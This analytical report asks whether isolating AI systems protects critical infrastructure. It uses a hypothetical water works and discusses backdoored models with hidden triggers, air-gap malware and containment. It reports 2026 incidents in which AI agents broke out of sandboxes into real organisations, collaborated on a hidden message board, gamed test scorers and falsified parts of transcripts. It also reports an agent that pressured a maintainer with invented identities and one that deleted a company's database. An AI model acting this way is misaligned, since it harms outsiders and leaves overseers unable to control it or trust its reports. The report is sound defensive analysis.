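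These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources and disagree about who the carrier was. They are still compatible with the contractor route, because the 2019 report dates the human carrier to 2007 and the release through five companies to 2009 and 2010. This fits Langner's suspicion that the attackers made the later version spread by itself because they had lost direct access to authorised staff.

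The risk from insiders is a weak argument for connecting a plant, however. Someone with a pass and a USB stick can do as much harm at a connected site, where they may also be able to attack remotely with a stolen password.

### Malware built to cross gaps

ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to operate on air-gapped networks and found that every one used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Usually, malware on an office computer copies itself to any USB drive that someone plugs in. When an employee plugs the drive into an isolated machine, the malware runs there, either through a flaw in Windows or because the user opens a disguised file. It then copies documents to the drive, and the malware on the office computer sends them to the attacker when the drive is plugged in there again. In rarer cases no online computer was involved,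 and the attackers seem to have had a helper on site.

All 17 sets of malware were designed for spying, although at least one also carried out sabotage. ESET attributes them all to advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-resourced groups that pursue a chosen target over a long period. About half could only send data out, so the attackers could not update the malware or give it new commands. Researchers have shown that malware can also communicate across an air gap through covert channels such as sound or radiation, but ESET found no confirmed use of this in a real attack, so defenses should address USB drives first.

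Seventeen is a minimum, because security companies discover new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and isolated machines send none. Several of the known sets had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

In 2019 GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats, attacked air-gapped systems at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*. Once running on an isolated machine, one of the group's tools could launch programs from a USB drive without anyone clicking on them. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a newer toolset that the group used against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. Some infected machines collected files,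 some passed on commands and others sent the stolen material out. The aim was very likely theft, and neither victim ran physical equipment.

Ordinary malware also travels on drives, but much less often than over the internet. Kaspersky's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the company's software blocked threats from removable media on 0.24% of industrial computers, the lowest share in the period the report covers. It blocked threats from the internet on 7.61% of computers, about thirty times as many, and threats from email on 2.84%. The highest rate for removable media in any industry and region was 1.34%, in East Asia's electric power industry.

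Kaspersky's figures count blocked threats, not infections, and only on computers that report to Kaspersky, which air-gapped ones normally cannot do. The figures therefore mostly describe plants that still have some connection. A plant that disconnects would avoid nearly all internet and email threats, but its staff would use removable drives more, so its rate of threats from those drives would probably rise. CISA and ASD's ACSC list infected drives among the risks of isolation and warn that the machines used to scan them may themselves miss updates.

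### Tampered models and documents

An isolated AI system still relies on imported components, including its model. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, including its training data, model parameters, software libraries, reference documents and update channels. If an attacker tampers with any of these before import, the plant's staff will bring the fault inside and install it themselves.

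A tampered model is harder to recognise than an infected program. Antivirus software mostly looks for code that resembles known malware or behaves like it, but a model is mostly numbers, and none of them looks wrong by itself. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a chosen condition, called a trigger, appears in its input. At the water works, the model might forecast chlorine demand correctly until very cloudy water arrives at a certain temperature, then output the lowest permitted dose. The controller's band would limit the damage, but the towns would get the weakest treatment when the river was dirtiest.

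Some model file formats can also contain ordinary program code that runs when the file is opened. An attacker can use such a file as malware without altering the model's behaviour. An operator can avoid this by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers and descriptive labels.

Documents need the same care. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical power grid operator whose AI assistant searches manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

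The closest precedent for a tampered model is fast16, sabotage malware from 2005 that researchers at the security company SentinelOne publicly described in April 2026. It altered the results of high-precision calculation software. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was also meant to spread so that computers across a facility would produce equivalent wrong results. An engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on a colleague's machine would have seen the wrong result confirmed. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state and quotes an account in which the possible consequences range from faulty research to catastrophic equipment damage. Fast16 was not an AI attack, and nothing published so far shows that it crossed an air gap, but a plant that checks a tampered model against a copy on its backup server would be misled in the same way.

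A provider that monitors one model at fifty plants might notice that it behaves oddly during storms. An isolated plant has only its own records for comparison and may mistake the model's fault for a change in the river. But an attacker who takes over the provider's update channel can send a bad model to all fifty plants within hours. An isolated plant that waits a few weeks before installing an update may hear of the problem in time, as long as someone on its staff follows outside news.

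### Checks before import

Staff can check where a model came from, whether anyone has changed it and how it behaves. Thapa and colleagues recommend provenance controls, including an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of the system's components. For the water works, a useful inventory would list the training data, any downloaded model the supplier started from, the software libraries, and everyone who altered the model. Staff can use it to find a component from an untrusted source, but only if the people who wrote it knew where the component came from and reported it honestly.

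A digital signature lets a plant detect changes made to a model file in transit. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The plant computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one parameter since the signing, the check fails. But the check succeeds if the attacker tampered with the model before the supplier signed it, or stole the key. Stuxnet's later version used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate driver software on Windows. A supplier that discovers such a theft can cancel the key, but an isolated plant will keep accepting files signed with it until someone brings in notice of the cancellation.

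Testing can catch faults that were already there when the supplier signed the file. Engineers can run the model on past readings and compare its doses with those that worked. This test will miss a trigger that never occurred in those readings, so they should also try invented conditions. The simplest model that does the job is the easiest to check this way. If the dosing model reads only the current flow, temperature and cloudiness, and the engineers divide each into 100 steps, there are 100<sup>3</sup>, or one million, combinations. A computer can try them all quickly, although a very narrow trigger could still fall between two steps. But if the model reads the last 24 hourly values of each, it has 72 inputs and 100<sup>72</sup>, or 10<sup>144</sup>, combinations, which is more than any computer could try. A language model accepts even more varied input.

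### How much protection remains?

Langner thinks that people who emphasised air gaps after Stuxnet had not understood the attack. He is right about operators who believe that a gap makes other defences unnecessary. But his own analysis shows that the gap made the attack much harder. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and, he infers, a working replica with real uranium gas for testing. Because they could not direct the malware once it was on the controllers, it had to follow fixed instructions, and a change in the number of centrifuges would have made the early version useless.

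He also denies that only a state could mount similar attacks. He expects imitators to choose power stations, chemical plants and other civilian sites, because these use standard products and are easier to reach. Standard products are a concern even for isolated plants, since malware written for one could work at another. But isolation makes plants harder to reach, so this part of his forecast supports isolating them.

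Known attacks also suggest that isolated systems are harder to breach. ESET counted 17 sets of malware for isolated networks in about fifteen years, all from highly capable groups. In July 2026, intruders disrupted water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities through exposed controllers, without needing a software flaw. The comparison is rough, because one set of malware can have many victims, successful attacks on isolated sites are harder to discover, and nobody knows how many sites of each kind exist. Even so, the difference in effort is large. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas calls air-gapping "not a silver bullet" but says it gives extra protection. CISA and ASD's ACSC rate physical isolation as the most effective protection for vital systems.

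AI may make isolated systems easier to attack by supplying the industrial knowledge that Stuxnet's makers had to gather. The attacker still needs a person or device to carry the malware in, and cannot watch what happens inside in real time. If checks at an isolated water works catch 99% of tampered files, and an attacker tampers with every monthly update for a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11%, assuming the attempts are independent. Against a connected system, an attacker could make twelve attempts in a minute and learn from each reply.

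## Can isolation contain an AI system that acts beyond its instructions?

The makers of Stuxnet needed someone to carry their malware into Natanz. An AI system that acts beyond its instructions needs no carrier, because the operator has already installed it. Isolation then has to keep the danger in instead of out. The argument that it can do so has four steps:

1. An AI system can harm people beyond the site only through something that connects it to them.
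2. Physical separation removes all the network connections.
3. The paths that remain are people, carried media, the AI's written output and the plant itself. They are slower than a network and easier to watch.
4. Harm from the AI therefore stays on site, or staff notice it before it spreads.

This containment argument doesn't depend on why the AI misbehaves. If it is sound, a plant operator doesn't have to predict when an AI agent will overstep its task, which developers cannot yet do reliably.

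### A very low risk in 2021

*WebGPT* (2021), a paper from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a language model that answered questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. One risk the researchers considered was that such a model, if given access to web forms, could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If the model happened to do this during training, the training would probably reinforce the behavior.

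"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" judges the risk from its model to be very low. The browser let the model only send search queries and follow existing links, and the model's abilities seemed far below what it would need to get around those limits. But the paper warns that more capable models could be much more dangerous, and that the burden of proving web access safe should rise with capability, "even at train time".

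### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents now work in sandboxes, which are virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what a program can reach. The company switched off internet access for some training and testing tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past these restrictions during training in May and during tests of their hacking ability in July. The second time, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

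OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they had no legitimate way to solve. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible, paused some of its training and began to rebuild its sandboxes.

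The news prompted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models in six of those runs had broken into the systems of three real organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had used a test environment supplied by a contractor, Irregular, and had told the models in writing that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models had no barrier to overcome. In one run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

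The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and carried on. Another suspected it early in the run, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The newest stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of improvement, though it cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It regards the failures as closer to operational mistakes than to a fault in the models' aims. But engineers normally test a control system on a simulated plant first, and an AI agent that mistook the real plant for the simulation could do great damage even if its aims were sound.

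The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. The sandbox that protected AISI's internal systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. However, only the models' own training kept them from misusing the internet, and AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, three days after the behaviour began, and found no resulting harm. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough, although *WebGPT* had called for this kind of review.

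Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions other possible cases of rogue behaviour, reported by Meta and by Frontier Security, which was using a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli contractor, which may have left a test environment online by mistake. Plants that use the same contractor could likewise all be affected by its mistakes.

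### Did any physical separation fail?

None of these boundaries was physical. OpenAI relied on software restrictions inside a shared cloud, Anthropic on a setting that nobody had verified, and AISI on the models' restraint. The incidents are strong evidence against trusting a software rule to contain a capable AI agent. They aren't evidence for or against the claim that physical separation removes the network paths, because no agent faced a physically separate network.

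Isolation can contain an AI system that acts beyond its instructions, almost by definition, as long as the separation is real. Anthropic and its contractor both mistakenly believed that their environment was offline, and a plant's staff may make the same mistake about a network with a forgotten modem. The mistake is more dangerous with an AI agent because it may search for a way out, whereas ordinary software does not use a connection it doesn't need. A wireless card in the AI server should also count as a connection, even when it is switched off, since software may be able to switch it on. Staff who want to rely on physical separation have to remove the card.

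OpenAI's own repairs do not go as far as separation. According to its technical report, the company now protects high-risk work with two independent sets of network controls, one on the sandbox and one on the surrounding infrastructure. If each set would fail against one attempt in 100, and the failures are independent, both would fail against one attempt in 10,000. But if the same administrator account can change both sets, an agent that obtains the account defeats both. OpenAI similarly concludes in the report that no single control should ever count as fully robust.

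It is harder to say how likely a plant's AI is to try to get past its boundary. All three organisations had given their models hacking tasks and switched off safeguards that customers normally get. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The concern is with AI agents, not with systems like the dosing model at the water works, which has no tools to do anything of the kind.

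However, an isolated AI agent may lack those safeguards. An operator who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get the provider's monitoring service. Galpin-Swan (2026) notes in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* that a fully disconnected site has to build its own monitoring, access control and audit around the model. He works for DXC Technology, which sells such services, but his list matches what was missing from the tests. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

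The type of task also matters. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. At AISI, a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. A plant can create the same situation by accident. If an agent is told to keep chlorine at its target level and the dosing pump fails, nothing it is allowed to do will work. Its instructions should therefore let it give up and call an operator.

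### People, drives and written output

Without a network connection, the AI can still affect the outside through what people read and carry. How fast information can leave this way depends on what the AI produces. Suppose the dosing model picks one of 100 possible set points every five minutes. Each choice can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(100), or about 6.6 bits, of information, so the day's 288 choices can carry about 1,900 bits, or 240 bytes. At that rate, even a perfectly hidden message of 3,000 characters, about a page, would take almost two weeks. A language model that writes maintenance reports can fill that page in seconds, and a technician may carry thousands of such pages out on one drive.

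Reports are also harder to monitor than numbers. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified small passages. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors ultimately read, so the two findings may concern different records. In either case, a plant should not rely on an AI agent's own account of its actions. The controller can record every command it receives in a log that the agent cannot write to.

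Good records are of little use if nobody understands them in time. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. The company had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Engineers at a regional water works may do no better than OpenAI, which builds such agents and still misread the warnings for weeks.

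An isolated AI system could still get out with the help of the people who work with it. In the worst of AISI's cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. This is good evidence that an alert person can stop an AI agent, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was also dealing with strangers, whom people tend to distrust. Operators at an isolated plant would be dealing with a system their employer had approved and that had given them sound advice for months. If it asked them to plug in a cable or copy a file to an office computer, they might well do it.

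A column in Communications of the ACM, written about malware, argues that cutting a network creates new pathways, such as laptops and USB drives, that are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. "Just as easy" is too strong, given how few groups are known to have crossed an air gap. The point about management is more convincing, because a firewall can log every connection automatically, while a drive carried by hand leaves a record only if the person carrying it makes one. The paths that remain after isolation are slower than a network connection, but they are easier to watch only if the plant keeps them few and the AI's output simple.

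### The plant as a path

The containment argument is weakest at the plant itself. The agents in the laboratories had little of value within reach, so they had to get out before they could do serious harm. An AI system at a water works can reach every household in the area through the water mains without the internet, and one at a power station can reach its customers through the grid. No operator can remove these connections, because the plant exists to supply people through them.

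Isolation protects outside computers from the AI but leaves it with access to the equipment that can do the most harm. Disconnecting a language model in an office cuts it off from most of what it could damage, but a model that can reprogram a chlorine controller could still cause the more serious harm after it is disconnected.

Vallas's *Containing AI agents of chaos* describes an incident at PocketOS in which an AI agent tried to fix what looked like a configuration problem and deleted the company's entire customer database, with its backups, in nine seconds. The agent had found a login with excessive permissions in an unrelated file. Vallas's employer, Goldilock Secure, promotes disconnecting networks on demand, but cutting the outside connection would not have separated the agent from the database.

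The AI does not have to be a capable agent to cause harm, either. Computertrends' *Chybující AI?* reports a prediction by Gartner analyst Wam Voster that a misconfigured AI in a physical control system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In his example, a forecasting model on a power grid misclassifies rising demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. The article gives no evidence for the date, but the mechanism is plausible and requires no outside connection. Voster wants authorised operators to have an override that works whatever the AI is doing.

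Isolation gives the plant some protection from its own AI. OpenAI's agents used logins they found on the internet and one another's discoveries. An isolated agent could not get logins from the internet, but it might still learn what other agents had discovered. If the water works ran one AI agent for maintenance and another for dosing, and both used the same file server, they could exchange messages there as OpenAI's agents did. An isolated site with several agents therefore also needs internal boundaries.

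The AI's effect on the water depends mostly on its permissions. The dosing model cannot go outside the range the engineers set, but an agent allowed to reprogram the controller could remove that limit and underdose the water until the second sensor shut off the supply. It could do this in either the connected or the isolated design.

### Should AI stay out of isolated networks?

Erik Vaughan, a cyber security entrepreneur, accepts that isolation alone is not enough and proposes to keep AI away from the equipment as well. He argues that engineers already know how to limit what a model can reach, but that working out whether it can be trusted is a research problem with no deadline. According to *Firma řízená agenty*, Computertrends' report on a conference speech he gave, he would take off the public internet only those systems whose takeover could endanger many lives at once. He lists control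 of the power grid, water supply and sewage treatment, national payments, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, and the command of weapons.

Two rules would apply to critical installations. The first is that nothing may enter from outside, so each system runs on its own network, sends data out only through a data diode, and communicates with other critical sites over private lines. The second is that nobody may install AI inside as a controller, an operator or an agent with access to valves. A model outside may read the plant's data through the diode but may not write anything back. The second rule addresses the objection that an isolated AI could still operate the pumps, and it would work even if nobody ever learned to predict how models behave.

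It would also prohibit a product category that already exists. Vaughan cites AI agent platforms that vendors advertise for "fully disconnected" use in critical infrastructure, and a GE Vernova product that links grid control systems with office computing so that AI can use control-room data.

Computertrends also reports his replies to objections. He answers the complaint that isolation slows innovation by saying that critical systems are no place to innovate. He disputes the claim that these systems are already isolated, noting that the Minnesota water plants were connected through mobile modems and citing a CISA report on election systems in which the air gap was often only assumed. He concedes that Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but says that isolation means an attack that a machine could otherwise drift into by chance again requires a person, a plan and physical presence. This last reply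 is persuasive for the 2026 incidents, in which no person had planned an attack.

Vaughan's reply on inconvenience is weaker. In 2021 an attack on the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, stopped deliveries although the pipeline's controls were unharmed. Vaughan concludes that whatever can cause physical damage should be isolated and everything else can stay connected. But if safety includes keeping an essential service running, isolating only the physically dangerous systems leaves some of the risk in place. Isolating the pipeline's controls would have helped only if the company had been able to keep delivering fuel without its billing system.

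Cost is another difficulty. Vaughan notes that energy companies own so much unused optical fibre that they rent it out. But a water company that rents its lines from a telephone carrier may own none.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, prefer to start with the functions that must not fail and engineer the worst failures "out of digital reach", without disconnecting systems wholesale. At the water works, the engineers could fit a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose at normal flow. No AI system, intruder or faulty sensor could then make it deliver one, however the network was connected. A small pump does not prevent underdosing, though, and engineers can design out only the failures they have thought of. But the method would protect the towns even if Vaughan's rules were broken, and a plant can adopt both.

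The ban on AI inside is also broader than the evidence supports. The agents that misbehaved in 2026 were large language models with software tools and long, open-ended tasks. A small forecasting model with one bounded output has almost none of those features, though it can still be wrong. Vaughan cites advice from the NSA and CISA to pass plant data to a separate AI system, but in their joint guidance on AI in industrial plants, the agencies urge caution with active control without prohibiting it.

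Vaughan's second rule is justified for an AI agent that could reprogram a controller or command equipment without limits, because isolation does not prevent the harm such an agent can do on site. At the water works, the rule would forbid all three designs, since the model sends set points to the controller in each. The model would have to move to the far side of a data diode, and an operator would have to read its forecast there and enter the dose by hand each time a storm changed the river.

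## What does safety lose when an AI system is isolated?

Isolation keeps attackers away from the water works, but it also stops the engineers who built its dosing model from seeing when the model goes wrong or sending a correction. Staff on site can do some of this work, so how much safety is lost depends partly on how many staff there are and what they know.

### A forest felled upstream

The dosing model's forecasts will become less accurate if the river changes in a way that its training data did not cover. This drift is easy to miss because the system keeps running.

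Suppose a landowner upstream fells a forest that stood on peat. Rain then washes dissolved organic matter into the river, which uses up chlorine but hardly clouds the water. The model's only inputs are flow, temperature and cloudiness, which all look normal, so it underestimates how much chlorine the water needs.

Some invented numbers show how the error grows. The controller holds the chlorine at the set point just after the dosing pump. The water then normally loses 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre during a few hours in a tank, so the model chooses a set point of 1.0 to leave 0.5 at the outlet. The second sensor, at the outlet, closes the valve if the level drops to 0.2. After the felling, the loss in the tank grows by 0.005 milligrams per litre each day, so after *t* days the level at the outlet is 0.5 − 0.005*t*. On day 60 it reaches 0.2, the valve closes, and the towns have only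 the water in their storage tanks. A storm that doubled the error could close the valve as early as day 30.

At the connected site, the provider's engineers compare the forecasts with the outlet readings every day. Even with a sound model, the daily error has a standard deviation of, say, 0.05, so one low reading is weak evidence of a problem. If the daily errors are independent, their seven-day average has a standard deviation of 0.05/√7, or about 0.019. If the engineers investigate whenever the seven-day average is off by more than three times that, they will notice the drift on day 15.

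The isolated site sends its records to the provider once a month. If one batch leaves on day 14, just before the error appears, the next leaves on day 44, when the outlet level has fallen to 0.28. With quarterly batches, the valve could close before anyone at the provider saw the problem.

However, the readings that reveal the drift come from a sensor inside the plant, so a technician with a spreadsheet could run the same test and find the error on day 15. Even a simple alarm at 0.3 would warn the control room on day 40. Isolation therefore delays detection only where the operator has left the checking to the provider. Local staff may also know about the felling, which a distant engineer would have to guess.

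Once staff at either site know the river has changed, they can raise the set point by hand or go back to ordinary control. Retraining the model takes longer, especially for the isolated site, because it requires readings taken after the change.

An isolated site may also have less data for training its AI system. For *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications*, a study published by the Swedish energy research centre Energiforsk, Sütfeld and Thore (2025) interviewed nine employees of the companies that run Sweden's and Finland's nuclear plants. At some plants, data produced on the site must stay there. A neural network can retain parts of its training data, so the model may have to stay there too, which makes it harder to train one model on data from several plants. The water works' model might then be trained without data from another works whose river changed in the same way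 years earlier. Federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place, could help, but an isolated site would have to exchange each round of training results by hand.

### Late security updates

Attackers can find the flaw that a security update fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then build an attack on machines that still run the old one. This used to take scarce expertise. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 21 Windows fixes, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that the median time companies took to repair critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. Those figures cover companies in general,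 and plants are probably slower because they have to wait for planned outages.

An isolated plant waits even longer for updates than a connected one, because someone has to carry each update in on a drive, which may itself be infected. But each day of delay is less dangerous there, because an attacker still has to get inside.

Unpatched flaws become dangerous when something gets in or when the plant reconnects. CISA and ASD's ACSC list missed updates among the risks of isolation and tell operators to allow for those updates when reconnecting a system. If the makers of a plant's software fix one serious flaw a month, a plant that has installed nothing for a year has twelve known serious flaws. Plugging in a cable for a vendor's visit exposes all of them at once. The Slammer worm got into Davis-Besse through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier.

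### Recalls and emergency help

Suppose the provider discovers that its dosing model gives dangerously low forecasts when the river is close to freezing. If the plant is connected, the provider can withdraw the faulty version the same afternoon. If the plant is isolated, the provider has to phone the control room and ask the operators to switch the model off. This may take only a few minutes longer, if someone answers and the provider knows which version the plant runs.

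The developer of an open-weight model may not know that the plant uses it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor or withdraw a model once they release its weights. Somebody at the plant therefore has to follow news about the model, as staff should already do for their other software.

Isolation prevents the provider from monitoring a single site for misuse or tampering, and a phone call can't replace that monitoring. If someone swaps the model file or asks a language model how to silence an alarm, the provider may notice if the system is connected, but receives no data to check if it is isolated. Anthropic told a US court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company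 had an interest in stressing this because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The statement will reassure a customer who fears interference from the provider, but it should not reassure a plant that relies on the provider to catch faults.

In an emergency, an outside specialist can log in to a connected plant and look at the readings within minutes. At an isolated plant, the specialist has to travel there or ask an operator to describe the screens over the phone. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect operators to compete for vendors and incident responders in a crisis, so time spent traveling matters more then. A specialist who needs an hour per plant could help eight connected plants in an eight-hour day, but only two isolated ones if each visit also takes three hours of travel.

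During a widespread cyberattack, though, many connected plants would disconnect and lose their remote help too. The agencies therefore advise operators to be able to isolate their plants and carry out the first stage of recovery without outside help. A plant that runs in isolation every day has more practice at working without outside help than one that disconnects for an annual exercise.

### Smaller and older models

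The nuclear companies in the Energiforsk study mainly want to use language models to search their documents. One company has about four million of them. Almost all the uses they are considering involve classified data that must not leave the premises, so the models would have to run on the companies' own machines.

To run at a useful speed, a language model has to fit into the memory of the graphics processors. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes before it does any work. Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the model but makes its calculations less precise. Sütfeld and Thore compared the options for one such model, Meta's Llama 3, at 2024 prices:

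| Bits per parameter | Memory needed | Suggested graphics processor | Approximate hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 GB or more | Two A100s | 500,000 kronor |
| 4 | 40 GB or more | One A6000 | 80,000 kronor |
| 3 | 30 GB or more | One A6000 | 80,000 kronor |
| 2 | 21 GB or more | One 4090 | 50,000 kronor |

The smallest version runs on hardware that costs a tenth as much. According to research the study cites, its performance may drop by as little as 10 to 20%. The drop could be larger on some tasks.

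Smaller models did well in the study's comparison of test scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best models with fewer than 100 billion parameters came close to the 90% that the test's creators estimate for human experts. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored about 87%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89%. But the developers reported these scores themselves, and some of the questions may have been in the training data. Practical experience was less encouraging, as one company was trying out a small offline model that could handle only a few documents at a time. Language models also tend to do worse in languages with less text online, which matters at plants whose manuals are in Finnish or Swedish.

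Open-weight models have improved a lot since the study, but so have closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest open-weight models may need more hardware than a plant's operator wants to buy. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail by up to a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

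The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be somewhat wider in hacking skills. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in its tests, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI later put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. A plant needs its AI to be good at hacking only if it uses the AI to search its own network for intruders, who may have a stronger model. A weaker model is also less likely to find a way past the plant's own barriers.

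All these estimates describe the newest open-weight models, but a plant may keep its model for years. If an isolated site installs the best open-weight model available and replaces it every two years, it starts each cycle four months behind the closed models and ends it 28 months behind, assuming the gap between new open-weight and closed models stays the same. The average lag is 16 months, of which 12 come from the two-year replacement cycle and four from using an open-weight model.

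Some isolated customers can also get closed models. Anthropic's Claude runs on classified Pentagon networks, according to Newsday, although Sütfeld and Thore describe closed models as available only through the cloud. A classified network can link many sites, so an AI system on it is not necessarily strictly isolated. Google supplies the US Air Force with a portable air-gapped computer for AI and other work classified up to "Secret", according to Kobuke of Google Public Sector. A regional water company may not be offered similar arrangements.

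Much of the work in a plant doesn't need such a model. Two of the Nordic nuclear companies look for cracks in welds with a system called TrueFlaw, which runs on a computer with no internet connection. In a 2022 field trial, it reduced the scans that inspectors had to review from 7.1 kilometres to 140 metres. The dosing model is similarly narrow, and an extra sensor for dissolved organic matter would improve it more than a larger model would. The capability gap matters most for open-ended questions, such as when an operator on a night shift asks a language model to explain an unfamiliar combination of alarms.

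### Does a frozen model stay safe?

Some engineers would count the lack of updates as an advantage. If nobody changes a model, its test results still apply to the running model. A dosing model of this kind always gives the same output for the same readings, so engineers can test it thoroughly once and put the results in the safety case. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open-weight models, which give users a dependable base that providers cannot change or retire.

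An update, by contrast, can introduce a fault at every site that receives it. Retraining is risky even when the provider does it carefully. If the provider retrains the dosing model on readings from the first autumn after the felling, the new version may forecast better on average but worse during the spring snowmelt, which those readings don't cover. The plant would have to repeat its tests for every version. If updates came monthly and each took two weeks to test, the engineers would spend almost half the year testing.

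But tests show that a frozen model is safe only under the conditions they cover. Sixty days after the felling, the model would still pass its original test with the same score while the outlet valve was closing. To catch this, engineers have to repeat the test regularly with recent readings, even though the model has not changed. If the dosing model then fails, they must choose between an old version that no longer fits the river and a new one they have not yet tested.

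Freezing a model doesn't require isolation either. The operator of a connected plant can keep the daily monitoring and agree with the provider that nothing changes without the operator's consent. The operator then depends on the provider to honour the agreement and keep supporting the old version. At an isolated site, the operator doesn't have to trust the provider to hold back updates, because none can arrive unless the site's own staff install them.

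### Secrecy or safety?

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, February 2026), a paper from the American defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. Several of its reasons concern secrecy. Cloud providers can see everything their customers ask, and Samsung's confidential source code leaked through ChatGPT. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restrict where organisations may send data.

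These reasons are strong for an intelligence agency but weaker for a waterworks. River readings contain no personal data, and nobody is harmed if a competitor learns how cloudy the water is. Secrecy does affect safety when data, such as network diagrams and controller programs, would help an attacker. An operator can keep those files away from a connected dosing model, which doesn't need them.

Viggh and Tsagaratos also give reasons that bear on safety: prompt injection, hidden biases that could distort decisions, and the loss of control and operational independence. Isolation gives only partial protection against prompt injection. It does not by itself reduce hidden bias, because a downloaded model keeps its biases and the provider can no longer correct them. Independence is the strongest of these arguments for a water works, because a model on the plant's own server keeps working when an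 outside cable breaks or the provider shuts down its service.

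## What happens when a connected AI system loses its link or its provider?

A model on the provider's servers stops helping the plant as soon as the plant can't reach it. That can be dangerous even without an attack or a mistake by the model. The network link may fail or slow down, or the cloud service that runs the model may go down. The provider may withdraw, change or suspend the model, sometimes on a government's orders. A faulty update may also disable the service for every customer at once.

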